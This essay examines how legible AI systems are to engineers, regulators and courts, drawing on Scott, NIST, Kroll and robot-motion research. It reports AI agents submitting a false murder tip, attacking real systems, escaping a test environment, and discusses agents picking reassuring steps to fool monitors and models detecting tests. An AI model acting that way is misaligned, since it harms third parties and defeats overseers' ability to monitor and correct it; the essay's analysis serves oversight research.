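# Legibility of AI systems: making AI behaviour readable to overseers, and why governance may depend on it

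## What it means for an AI system to be legible

An AI system is legible to the extent that the people responsible for overseeing it can work out what it does, and why, well enough to act on what they learn. Those people may be the developer's own staff, a company that deploys the system, an auditor, a regulator, a court or an incident investigator. The builders of most machines know the design, but AI developers train their systems instead of writing out the behaviour rule by rule, so even they often have to find out afterwards what a system did. This matters more now that many AI systems operate websites and other software by themselves instead of only answering questions.

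In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On July 18, the model submitted a false tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder listed there (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists sensitive forms on real websites as one of four categories of unintended action.

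The developer's engineers, a regulator and a court would all want to know how the agent did its task, but an answer that satisfies one may be useless to another. The engineers need to know how an exercise in made-up tasks led to a real submission so that they can fix the cause, which might be the instructions, the model's tools or its training. A regulator would care much less about this one form than about how often such things happen and whether the company notices them. A court would ask who told the model to do what, and whether the company could have foreseen the result.

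### What there is to read

Claude is a large language model, in effect one very long calculation. Its weights are numbers, typically billions of them, which training adjusts step by step until the model's output is good enough. When text comes in, the model converts it to numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which combines them with some of the weights. The intermediate results are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, ordinary software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. The weights stay the same from one user to the next, while the activations are new at every step. The weights contain no line for or against police forms, so reading them like a program reveals little.

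Leading models usually write some reasoning, in more or less ordinary language, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended checking this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but acknowledged that the method misses some misbehaviour.

An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. The model writes a request ("open this page", "press submit"), and other software executes it and adds the result to the text the model continues from. The transcript is the record of one run, including its messages, chain of thought, tool requests and results. It normally omits the model's activations, but anyone who has both the transcript and the weights can recompute them, at least approximately.

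A monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that reads transcripts or actions and flags suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes two kinds of monitoring. In the first, a classifier runs in real time. If it detects a model aggressively probing its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the action before the tool request runs, ends the task and alerts a human. In the second, monitors review transcripts of completed evaluations.

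### Scott's states and their subjects

The idea of legibility as a problem of government comes from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott described the premodern state as "partially blind". It knew very little about its subjects' wealth, landholdings and harvests, where they lived or who they were, so it taxed and conscripted them clumsily. Over several centuries, officials gave people permanent surnames, replaced local measures with standard ones and drew up registers of land and population. These changes replaced varied local customs with standard forms that an outsider in the capital could read. Scott wrote the book largely to warn about the damage such simplification can do, but his account of how states made their subjects legible is useful on its own.

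Scott's essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) describes how the city-state of Florence tried in 1427 to record its inhabitants' names, wealth, residences, landholdings and ages. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and only a tenth in the countryside, where people saw less of officials and had less use for surnames. Another example is a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work for locals but confuse an ambulance dispatcher, because several nearby towns have their own Durham Road, and the state's maps label the road Route 77.

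Two points apply to AI with little adjustment. First, whether something is legible depends on who is reading it. The road was already legible to the people who lived on it, and the new name made it legible to others. Second, Scott compared the state's records to abridged maps, which show only what interests the official. A tax collector doesn't need the history of a field, and an overseer of an AI system doesn't need every activation, provided the overseer has the information the job requires.

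A third, less comfortable parallel is that overseers of AI often depend on a source that can manipulate them. Scott observed that an outsider in an illegible village has to rely on a "local tracker", who can mislead them, and much of what overseers read is text written by the system they are examining. A land register is different because the field it describes has no part in writing it. People in Scott's cases did sometimes influence the record. Florentine households declared their own names, though reluctantly, and when France taxed windows and doors as a stand-in for the size of a house, peasants built houses with fewer of them. But an assessor could still walk round the house and count. Someone who reads a chain of thought is looking at evidence that the model produced, and needs some other means of checking it.

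Anthropic ran into this in 2026, after several of its models attacked real systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and had connected them to the open internet by mistake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The natural explanation is that the models took the real world for a simulation. Anthropic tested it on a transcript from one of them, Claude Mythos 5, by editing the text to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm. So the mistake about the simulation can't be the whole explanation of that run, however well it fits what the model had been writing. (This is one transcript, and the developer chose the edits.)

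As the same experiment suggests, overseers with the right access can rerun a model on an altered transcript as often as they like, whereas no official could repeat the Florentine census with one question changed. Overseers can also look inside the model. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) contrasts AI systems with expert witnesses, whose accounts of their own reasoning may be inaccurate or strategic, and calls the systems "mechanistically inspectable in ways that human brains are not". This describes what is possible in principle, and how much anyone can learn from such an inspection today is an empirical question.

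### A definition with four places

In May 2026 Singapore convened an international meeting to agree on priorities for AI safety research. One result was a companion document on AI agents, published in July, which sets out ten principles for managing their risks. The ninth is legibility, defined as the capacity to represent an agent's decision-making, including its planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning, in terms accessible to deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders. The document distinguishes this from auditability, its third principle, which concerns whether someone can reconstruct the agent's actions rather than whether people can understand them. An investigator with a complete log could reconstruct every click on the Philadelphia police site and still not know why the model pressed the button.

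The contrast is a good one, and the Singapore definition usefully specifies who the readers are. But an account can be accessible to those readers and still be wrong. The same document cites research in which models' written reasoning did not always match what produced their answers. The definition also groups operators, users and affected outsiders together, as if one representation would suit them all.

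*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) calls a decision legible when its maker has recorded it in their own terms so that a peer can assess it, and explicitly separates this sense from Scott's view from above. The paper also distinguishes approving an output from understanding it, which any definition of legibility needs to do. If an oversight scheme only requires a person to approve or reject an agent's output, someone who understands nothing about the output can satisfy it, because the scheme doesn't test whether they knew enough to decide.

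A working definition that meets these points is the following. *Legibility is the degree to which a given overseer can correctly work out what an AI system does, and why, well enough to make a given decision.* Spelled out, it is a relation with four places:

- which property of the system is in question
- to whom it is legible
- for which decision
- at what cost in time, skill and access

A system is legible only if its overseer understands it correctly. Overseers can feel well informed and be mistaken, so a satisfying explanation that nobody has checked does not show that a system is legible. How accurate the overseer's understanding must be depends on the decision. A monitor that is right nine times in ten may be good enough for choosing which transcripts a human should look at first, but it is far too unreliable to be the sole basis for releasing a dangerous model.

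Legibility depends partly on who is reading, because the same information affects people differently. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise agents, draws on earlier research in which information from AI systems was hard for some users to understand and misled others into relying on the system too much. A system can therefore become more legible when its inspector is trained, or less legible when a novice replaces an experienced reviewer, without any change to the system itself.

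Whether an agent is legible often depends on how much work it takes to read its behaviour. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents can operate at superhuman speed and scale, and that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the point of having an autonomous agent. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for its review of the security incidents, according to The Next Web. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 4,000 working years. Even if each transcript were readable on its own, the collection would be illegible to any team of humans without machine help.

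The Philadelphia case looks different once the four places are filled in. For Anthropic's engineers, the property is whatever led the model to make a real submission for an invented task, and the decision is what to change. They are well placed because they have the weights, and if they kept the transcript, they can alter the instructions and rerun the model to see whether it still submits the form. That might take days of skilled work, but it is harder to learn that there is a run worth examining.

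For a regulator, legibility means being able to tell how often a model behaves in a given way. One transcript, however clear, is almost no evidence of how often Claude models submit forms they should leave alone, so the regulator needs figures from many runs and some idea of how thoroughly the company searched. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified "to date" had minimal real-world impact. It left out the names of the organizations and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would, partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems. That is a fair reason, but an outside reader can't do much with the result. A regulator's main obstacle would be access, and getting more would probably require legal powers.

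A court has more time than anyone else and can call experts, but it needs evidence that has survived and can withstand an opponent's attempts to discredit it. It might have the least use for the model's inner workings. If liability depended on what the company instructed and what it could have foreseen, the instructions and the engineers' emails might matter more than the model's activations.

The police were also affected, as outsiders. A detective who receives a tip has to decide whether to follow it up, which depends on whether a person who knows something is behind it. The detective has the text of a web form and perhaps a few minutes to judge this. Whether a system is legible therefore depends on the decision someone has to make, even for one model on one day. A legislator who wants to require legibility will have to say which of these decisions the requirement is meant to serve.

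### The four surfaces

The definition leaves open what an overseer actually looks at. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offered a list in May 2026. Its four "oversight surfaces", in UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, are

- internal activations, the trace of the model's internal computations
- the chain of thought
- external actions, meaning how the system acts on the world
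- communication between agents

*Loss of Oversight*, the full study behind this list, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, instead counts five sources of evidence, including training that makes models more honest and the form in which a system stores its memories. Its main conclusion is that much of current oversight depends on features of today's systems that are likely to erode. The four surfaces are still a convenient division because they differ so much in who can access them. Activations require white-box access, meaning permission to inspect the model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. A chain of thought is available to anyone who has the full transcript. Actions often leave traces with third parties.

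Communication between agents is the newest of the four. When one agent plans a job and hands parts of it to others, some of the reasons for what happens are in the messages between them. These messages are mostly text today. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses an argument that they may not stay readable, because compressed signals and private shorthand make coordination more efficient but are harder for a human to follow.

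The Philadelphia police could see only the action. Taylor (2026), in a summary of *Loss of Oversight*, describes monitoring actions alone as a baseline that works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Submitting a tip about a murder is not obviously incriminating, because the site exists to receive such tips. An identical tip would have been a public service if the sender had known something about the murder.

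## How legibility differs from transparency, interpretability and auditability

The Philadelphia police had the full text of the false tip, which is all that transparency requires, but they could not tell from it what had led to the message. AI policy has several terms for seeing into AI systems, and a developer can often comply with a rule that uses one of them without making its system any easier to oversee.

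### The neighbouring terms

*Transparency* means that information about a system or its developer is available, whether or not anyone can understand it. *Interpretability* is research that explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. *Explainability* means giving reasons or accounts for particular outputs. *Auditability*, as used in the Singapore document, means being able to reconstruct afterwards what a system did. Legibility differs from all four because it requires a particular overseer to understand the system correctly.

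*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk management framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines transparency much as above but distinguishes explainability from interpretability differently. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability as the "meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". Under these definitions, transparency can show what happened, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what that means for the user.

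*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report by Broniatowski (2021), argues for this split at greater length and illustrates it with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. The driver can act on the interpretation alone, while the mechanic wants the explanation. Broniatowski draws on experimental psychology to argue that people also differ in how much technical detail they can turn into meaning, so a designer has to ask who the system should be explainable or interpretable to.

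AI researchers tend to use "interpretability" in almost the opposite way, to mean the study of a model's internal mechanisms, which in NIST's vocabulary yields explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Broniatowski quotes, uses the term in a third way. She calls a model interpretable if its builders have restricted its form so that people can use it or so that it respects what they know about the subject. An explainable model, in her usage, is an opaque one with a second model added to account for it. A contract that demands "interpretability" without defining it could therefore oblige the supplier to write clearer messages, fund a research team or replace the model.

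NIST's distinction works best for systems with one job. A credit score has a designed purpose, and a loan officer can ask what a score of 580 means for that purpose. The designed purpose is harder to identify when Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a task for a police website and carried it out. Anthropic's engineers would ask why the model submitted the form, but they would be asking for a cause, which NIST classifies as a "how" question. NIST (2026) has released a draft successor to the framework for public comment, so the definitions may change.

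### Five test cases

Each of the first four systems below has one of the neighbouring properties in full. The fifth needs none of them.

| Case | Property present | Legible enough for | Not legible enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights that nobody can interpret | Transparency | a tester deciding whether the model can do a given task | a regulator deciding whether it will behave well in situations nobody has tried |
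| A complete log of a million lines | Auditability | an investigator who knows which event to look for | a reviewer who must decide whether anything went wrong |
| A fluent explanation that is false | Explainability | no decision that rests on the explanation | anyone who believes it |
| A simple rule whose inputs are secret | A fully understood mechanism, the aim of interpretability | an auditor who can see the inputs | the person deciding whether to appeal |
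| Checkable outputs from unknown workings | None needed | a user deciding whether to accept one output | an operator deciding whether to stop checking |

Publishing a model's weights is about as far as disclosure can go. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, wrote that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system, and the point holds more strongly for weights, because programmers at least write code for other programmers to read. Publication still lets outsiders run the model on their own machines as often as they like and see what it does, but they have to guess how it behaves in cases they haven't tried.

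Reading the million-line log at a second per line would take one person about seven working weeks. A reader who knows what to look for, such as a message to one particular address, can search for it in moments. But a reader who wants to know whether the agent did anything it shouldn't have has no term to search for. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) notes that auditing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened, and that human reviewers may lack the understanding to find a given type of failure. Adding detail to a log can make it less legible, though never less auditable. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) cites research on privacy notices in which the quantity of information led people to disregard it altogether.

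A false explanation does more damage than no explanation. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant because of a postcode, but the accompanying explanation gives a short credit history as the reason. A reviewer who believes it will approve the decision and leave the real fault uncorrected. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because many explanation tools build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, stress that the simpler model may give the applicant's details different weights or use different details altogether. They quote Rudin's argument that the simpler model cannot be perfectly faithful, since a perfect imitation would make the original model unnecessary.

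Readers are not good at catching such errors. Kroll points out that a system's wrong answers come with explanations too, and that people are inclined to believe a machine. Technical training doesn't remove the problem. Larsson and colleagues report an experiment in which data scientists trusted visual explanations too much and failed to notice when the models misbehaved. Still, an explanation can be valuable when someone can test it. Broniatowski reproduces a well-known example in which a tool showed that an image classifier had mistaken a husky for a wolf because of snow in the background. A developer can check that by showing the classifier huskies on grass. A language model's written reasoning also needs to be tested.

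A benefits office might use a simple rule and investigate every claimant with more than 50 points. Anyone can understand the rule, but if the office won't reveal a claimant's points or what earned them, the claimant knows how the system works but cannot show that it has made a mistake. Something similar happened in the Netherlands, although the tax authorities used a learning algorithm rather than a simple rule. Busuioc and colleagues describe how it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background in checks on childcare benefits. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials told them they could not access its inputs.

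In the last case, the user needs to know nothing about the program. If a program splits a large number into two factors, a user can multiply them to check the answer, whether or not the program is trustworthy. But software that passes every test may also do something that nobody wrote a test for. Similarly, on Kroll's account of testing, a system that meets its specification is fit for its purpose only if the specification captures what people need. Safety-critical industries address this with assurance cases, documents that set out the evidence that a system operates as intended and are meant to convince a sceptical expert. An operator who wants to stop checking each output needs similar evidence or an understanding of how the system works.

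### Kroll's argument and the reply to it

Kroll would resist calling any system's workings unknown. People choose to build a system, decide that it is fit for some use and then use it, so their reasons are always there to examine. On this view, calling a system an inscrutable black box is a category error, because it mistakes a decision by the system's controllers for a property of the system itself.

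Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without tracing its mechanism, and borrows their names from logic, where one can define a collection by a rule or by listing its members. *Intensional* understanding comes from the design: what the system was for, who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why. Responsible organizations keep records of this. *Extensional* understanding comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll's example is COMPAS, a risk score that supports bail decisions in the United States. The news organization ProPublica reviewed COMPAS and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees, a disparity that no explanation of a single score would have revealed.

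If a system's controllers have neither kind of understanding, Kroll calls it malpractice. This seems right about responsibility, and it fits the Dutch officials well, but it is less convincing now as a claim about understanding. The intensional route works only to the extent that the design determines the behaviour. The design records of a large language model describe what its developers wanted and what they rewarded in training, but the model may have learned something else. For example, presumably no requirements document at Anthropic called for tips about murders.

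Kroll's partial answer is that designers can review and constrain a system even where they can't foresee exactly how it will interact with the world. That would help a court judge the decision to deploy a model on live websites, but it wouldn't help the engineers find out why the model pressed the button. Under the four-place definition, Kroll shows how the choice to deploy a system can be legible even if the system's conduct remains illegible to the people who made that choice.

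Busuioc and colleagues share Kroll's distrust of explanations, but they worry that explanation is replacing disclosure. They argue that transparency originally meant that outsiders could see for themselves, which they call a logic of disclosure. In debates about AI, it has come to mean that the provider explains, which they call a logic of communication. They give the European Central Bank as an older example of the logic of communication. Under pressure to release raw information, the bank argued that transparency also means structuring information so that the public can understand it. This leaves the institution in charge of what the public sees. An AI provider has the same control, since different explanation techniques can pick out different reasons for the same decision, and researchers have built explanation models that hide a system's bias from auditors.

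Kroll and co-authors argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient, and may help tax cheats game the system. Busuioc and colleagues accept that an ordinary citizen may learn nothing from the code, but reply that journalists, researchers and regulators can learn from it and raise the alarm on the citizen's behalf. If the code is secret, these experts have to reverse-engineer the model first. On gaming, Busuioc and colleagues borrow Rudin's reply that the way to game a well-designed credit score is to become more creditworthy.

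The two sides are closer than they appear in the exchange. Kroll also wants outsiders to be able to examine the whole design process, and warns that explanations can be "just-so" stories. They still disagree about who should do the checking. Kroll would often accept solid evidence that a system has the required properties, presented to users or to an oversight body. Busuioc and colleagues want the raw material given to people whom the provider did not choose.

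The second demand also matters for legibility. Most people can't read raw weights and logs, but without them an outsider may have no way to discover that a readable explanation is false. If the law required legibility but let developers satisfy it with their own summaries, it would repeat the substitution that Busuioc and colleagues object to.

### Predictable and legible motion

Roboticists define legibility more narrowly, and precisely enough to calculate it. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished legible motion from predictable motion, which people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently from part of the movement. The journal version, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*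 (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), compares the two to handwriting. People write their diaries predictably, with little effort, and take more trouble when someone else has to read the result.

Written as conditional probabilities, the two run in opposite directions:

- predictability depends on P(path | goal), the probability of the whole path if the observer knows the goal
- legibility depends on P(goal | path so far), the probability of the true goal once the observer has seen part of the path

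By Bayes' rule, P(goal | path so far) is proportional to P(path so far | goal) × P(goal), where P(goal) is how likely the observer considered the goal before seeing the path. To calculate P(path so far | goal), Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient movement, so a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises.

Suppose a robot hand is in front of two cups, and paths are compared by length. The red cup is 5 units straight ahead. The green cup is 3 units to the right and 4 ahead, so it is also 5 units away. The robot wants the green cup, but the observer initially thinks either cup is equally likely to be the goal. The observer can calculate the detour for each cup by adding the distance the hand has covered to the shortest distance from there to the cup, then subtracting the 5 units of the direct route. If that cup is the goal, the probability of the movement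 so far is roughly e to the power of minus the detour.

Suppose the hand heads straight for the green cup. After 3 units it has 2 left to go, so the detour for green is 0. The red cup is 3.16 units away, which makes the detour for red 1.16. The two likelihoods are 1 and 0.31, so the observer gives green a probability of 1/1.31, or 76%.

The hand could instead move 3 units to the right and then turn towards the green cup, 4 units ahead. At the turn, the detour is 2 for green and 3.83 for red. The likelihoods are 0.135 and 0.022, so green's share of the total is 86%. The observer has a better idea of the goal than after the same distance on the direct path. But this path is less predictable. It is 7 units long instead of 5, so an observer who knew that the robot wanted the green cup would have thought it about seven times less probable than the direct one.

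Dragan and Srinivasa tested the difference on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some rated how well the movement matched what they had expected. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and scored more for answering correctly early. The exaggerated movements averaged 6.75 and the direct ones 5.73, against 2.5 for random guessing, so the effect was real but small. People generally found the direct movements more predictable, except with HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers, which suggests that predictability also depends on the observer.

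If a robot exaggerates its movement so much that it strays too far from the expected path, people begin to think that it is broken or doing something else entirely. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the path can stray. The formula alone can't be used to detect this problem. In the cup example, the distance already covered counts equally against both cups and cancels out, so the calculation divides the whole probability between red and green however strange the path becomes, whereas a human observer can decide that the goal is neither cup.

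### An agent with ordinary steps and an unclear aim

The same arithmetic applies when an overseer watches an AI agent. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its customer database, and the agent starts by copying the database to a test server. This is a normal first step, but an agent that meant to pass the customers' details to someone else would also start this way. If one agent in a thousand intends such a theft, and both kinds of agent would make the copy nine times out of ten, then after seeing the copy the overseer should still put the chance of theft at one in a thousand. Fifty more steps that are equally likely under either aim would not change that estimate.

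A monitor that checks whether each step is normal for the assigned task measures predictability. It would pass all of these steps, correctly by that standard, but the overseer would learn nothing about the agent's aim. A step is evidence about the aim only if it is more probable under one aim than the other. If the agent then connects to an unknown outside server, which one in a thousand honest agents might do but half of dishonest ones would, the probability of theft rises to about one in three.

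So an agent can be more legible when it works in a slightly unusual way. Generating fake customer records for speed tests takes an agent extra effort, like the hand that swings to the right, but it is evidence that the agent isn't stealing data, because a thief would have no use for fake records. A written statement of the plan is weaker evidence, since a dishonest agent could write the same one. It raises the odds that the agent is honest only to the extent that dishonest agents are less likely to write it.

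The analogy with robots fails in two ways. First, the observer of the hand knows that there are two cups, but nobody can list every aim an AI agent might have. An overseer who considers only theft and honest work may overlook a third possibility, such as a misunderstood instruction. Second, the robot is built to help its observer, which may not be true of an AI agent. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the formalism to deception, where the robot chooses its movements to make the wrong goal look probable. An agent that can predict what its overseer will infer could similarly choose steps that look reassuring as well as ordinary.

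Overseers can avoid some of this difficulty by changing the agent's environment. If the company keeps names and addresses behind a separate permission, an agent tuning the database has little reason to request it, while an agent trying to collect customers' details must request it or go without them.

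## The argument that governance depends on legibility

A company that keeps its customers' names behind a separate permission protects them without learning anything about what its agent is trying to do. Plenty of good safeguards work like this, which is awkward for the claim that AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that control how people build and use AI systems, depends on legibility. The argument for the claim has four premises:

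1. Governing a system means acting differently according to what it does or is disposed to do.
2. This takes evidence that tracks the system's behaviour, meaning evidence that would probably have looked different if the behaviour had been different.
3. The governing body must be able to evaluate the evidence independently of the system and its developer.
4. Observed outcomes alone are too little evidence where harm is rare, delayed, irreversible or concealed.

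The conclusion is that without legibility, rules, audits, liability and correction cannot do their work.

The claim that governance depends on legibility is worth arguing about only if it means that overseers need to know something about how or why a system behaves, beyond a tally of its results. If legibility meant whatever understanding a decision requires, the claim would be true by definition, and a program that factors numbers would count as legible to a user who only multiplied the factors to check its answer. Only the fourth premise supports the claim in the first sense, so most of the serious objections concern that premise.

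### What each institution needs to read

An inspector who enforces a rule must be able to tell whether it has been broken. If the rule bans agents from entering computer systems without permission, the inspector needs a record of the systems the agent entered and a list of those it was allowed to enter. A rule against deceiving users is much harder to enforce. A false sentence may be an honest error, so the inspector has to find out whether the model had the right answer available when it wrote the wrong one.

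Government lawyers do similar work when they check that an agency's operations are legal. According to a Lawfare review of a book by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, these lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind national security algorithms, especially when private contractors train the algorithms. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, Deeks adds that AI tools shift power from an agency's lawyers to its engineers.

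Auditors have a wider remit, and only part of it concerns the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the risks an audit might cover into three levels. The model level includes dangerous capabilities and whether the tests for them are valid, the system level includes access controls, logging and incident response, and the governance level includes board oversight and pre-release decisions. An auditor can check most of the system and governance levels by reading the company's records and interviewing its staff, and only the model level requires the auditor to read the model or to rely on someone who has.

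To hold a company liable for harm from an AI system, a court has to establish that the system caused it. Under many liability rules, the court also has to decide whether the company took reasonable care, or what somebody intended. Rules about intention are hard to apply to AI agents. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. If no human did, a court could look for something like an intention in the agent's reasoning, or legislators could write a rule that doesn't depend on one. Either way, the court would need evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents without specifying what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. The defendant usually holds the logs that a claimant would need.

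To correct a system, engineers need to find the cause of a fault, or at least a change that removes it. They can sometimes find such a change by trial and error, retraining the model until the bad output stops. But then they don't know whether the model still behaves badly in situations they haven't tested.

### Accountability for what agents do

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers must not advance AI's capabilities at the expense of its scrutability. They start from several incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May and later broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. Google's Gemini escaped from an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies. They also cite the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

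Of these examples, the RubyGems attack best supports the argument. Independent researchers discovered only recently that OpenAI's agents had carried it out, so for months after the harm occurred, the public could not hold the company to account.

O'Keefe and Winter describe the incidents in the language of criminal law, writing that AI "turned guilty" in 2026 and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face took part in a "conspiracy". When courts use such words about people, whether they apply depends on what the person knew and wanted. Applying them seriously to an AI agent would require good evidence of why it acted, and an agent that can't be monitored leaves little such evidence.

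Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that describing agents as "going rogue" treats their autonomy as the cause of the Hugging Face breach and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible. Singh and Samir Passi use the term "delegated discretion" for an agent's freedom to choose how to pursue its task. The company decides how much discretion to grant, so an investigator should examine the company's decisions as well as the agent's.

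Like Kroll's argument about a system's controllers, this helps a court decide who should pay. It helps less with deciding whether to run the same model again with narrower permissions, because that depends on what the model would do with the permissions it still had.

### Rost's six requirements

If governance depends on legibility, it should get harder as AI systems outstrip the people who oversee them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, looks for signs of this in arrangements that already exist. Rost takes six requirements for legitimate authority from political theory and grades each arrangement on them as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Five of the arrangements govern AI:

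- risk scores such as COMPAS in US criminal sentencing
- the regulation of AI medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)
- the European Union's AI Act
- testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)
- the voluntary safety commitments of leading developers

The table gives Rost's grades, with the gap between the system's abilities and the overseer's widening from left to right.

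| Requirement | Sentencing | FDA | EU AI Act | UK AISI | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: reasons that the people bound by a decision could accept | strained | adequate | strained | strained | failing |
| Accountability: someone can observe, question and penalise conduct | strained | strong | strained | adequate | failing |
| Corrigibility: an outside power to correct or stop the system | adequate | strong | adequate | failing | strained |
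| Non-domination: affected people can contest decisions | strained | adequate | strained | strained | failing |
| Subsidiarity: authority at the lowest level that works | adequate | adequate | adequate | adequate | strained |
| Resilience: no single failure brings the arrangement down | adequate | strained | adequate | strained | failing |

Legitimacy and non-domination fall short most consistently, in four of the five cases. Rost argues that this is because both require people to understand what the system is doing. Citizens can't assess reasons they don't follow, and a defendant can't contest a score without knowing what went into it. Corrigibility depends instead on legal powers, which the FDA has and UK AISI lacks, because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding a system's architecture. Accountability needs both understanding and power, which may be why its grades vary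 widely.

The explanation is plausible, but the grades are weak evidence for it. Rost was the only grader, and acknowledges that the most capable systems in the sample also have some of the weakest institutions, so the strain could come from either capability or weak institutions. Ordering the cases by the age of their institutions would fit about as well.

Another problem is that the table provides little evidence on whether a wider gap makes legitimacy and non-domination harder to achieve. Its grades suggest that both are hard to achieve everywhere. They are already strained for sentencing tools, the simplest systems in the sample. One of these tools, COMPAS, is a statistical model that a trained reviewer could assess if the vendor didn't treat it as a trade secret. The grades are no worse for UK AISI, which tests some of the most capable systems. The two requirements fail only under voluntary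 commitments, where no outside authority exists.

Rost's account, which classifies kinds of opacity by whether disclosure would help, is more persuasive and does not rely on the grades. If a vendor keeps a formula secret, forcing it to disclose the formula solves the problem. Disclosure helps only partly when there is too much to review, as with the more than 1,250 AI devices the FDA has authorised, each of which a reviewer could assess given enough time. Disclosure fails if the model detects a test and behaves differently during it. It also fails if a developer writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, because no outsider has the standing to object.

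### Limits on computing power

A legal cap on the computing power used to train a model would ban every model that exceeded it, however well the model behaved. Inspectors could enforce the cap by counting chips and measuring electricity. If such a cap counts as governance, the first premise is false as it stands.

Rost's sixth case, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), helps explain the appeal. Its inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material without being able to build a bomb. Rost argues that AI capabilities offer nothing comparable to count. Tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, so a nuclear-style agency for AI would copy the institution without the measurements that make it work. An agency that monitored only chips, which are physical, could keep the inspectors' methods but would ignore what the models can do.

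Even so, someone has to choose the cap and decide when to change it. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow models as capable as those that once needed eight times the permitted computing power. Officials would notice this only by examining what the permitted models could do. A cap also could not distinguish a model that submits false tips to the police from one of the same size that does not.

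Compute limits therefore show that the premise is not true of all governance, but it still holds for any arrangement that permits some large models and forbids others, or lets one model do some jobs but not others. The FDA takes an intermediate approach to devices that change after approval. The manufacturer specifies in an advance plan which changes it may make, and any other change triggers a new review. Reviewers don't have to study every update, but someone has to be able to tell whether an update is within the plan. Rost considers this the most transferable idea in the sample, but expects it to stop working if a system can exploit the plan's boundaries.

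### Whether good enough evidence exists

Few people would dispute that governing AI by its behaviour requires evidence of that behaviour, but whether anyone can get that evidence is in doubt. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy cites a proof by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann that an observer who inspects and monitors a robot's program cannot always tell whether the robot will obey a given set of rules in every interaction with people or other robots.

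The result rules out only a method that is right about every program in every situation. An observer could still be right about one model in one kind of work, or about most models most of the time. Governance seldom has more certainty than that, and driving examiners, for example, pass candidates without proof that they will never crash.

A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 0.83 at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

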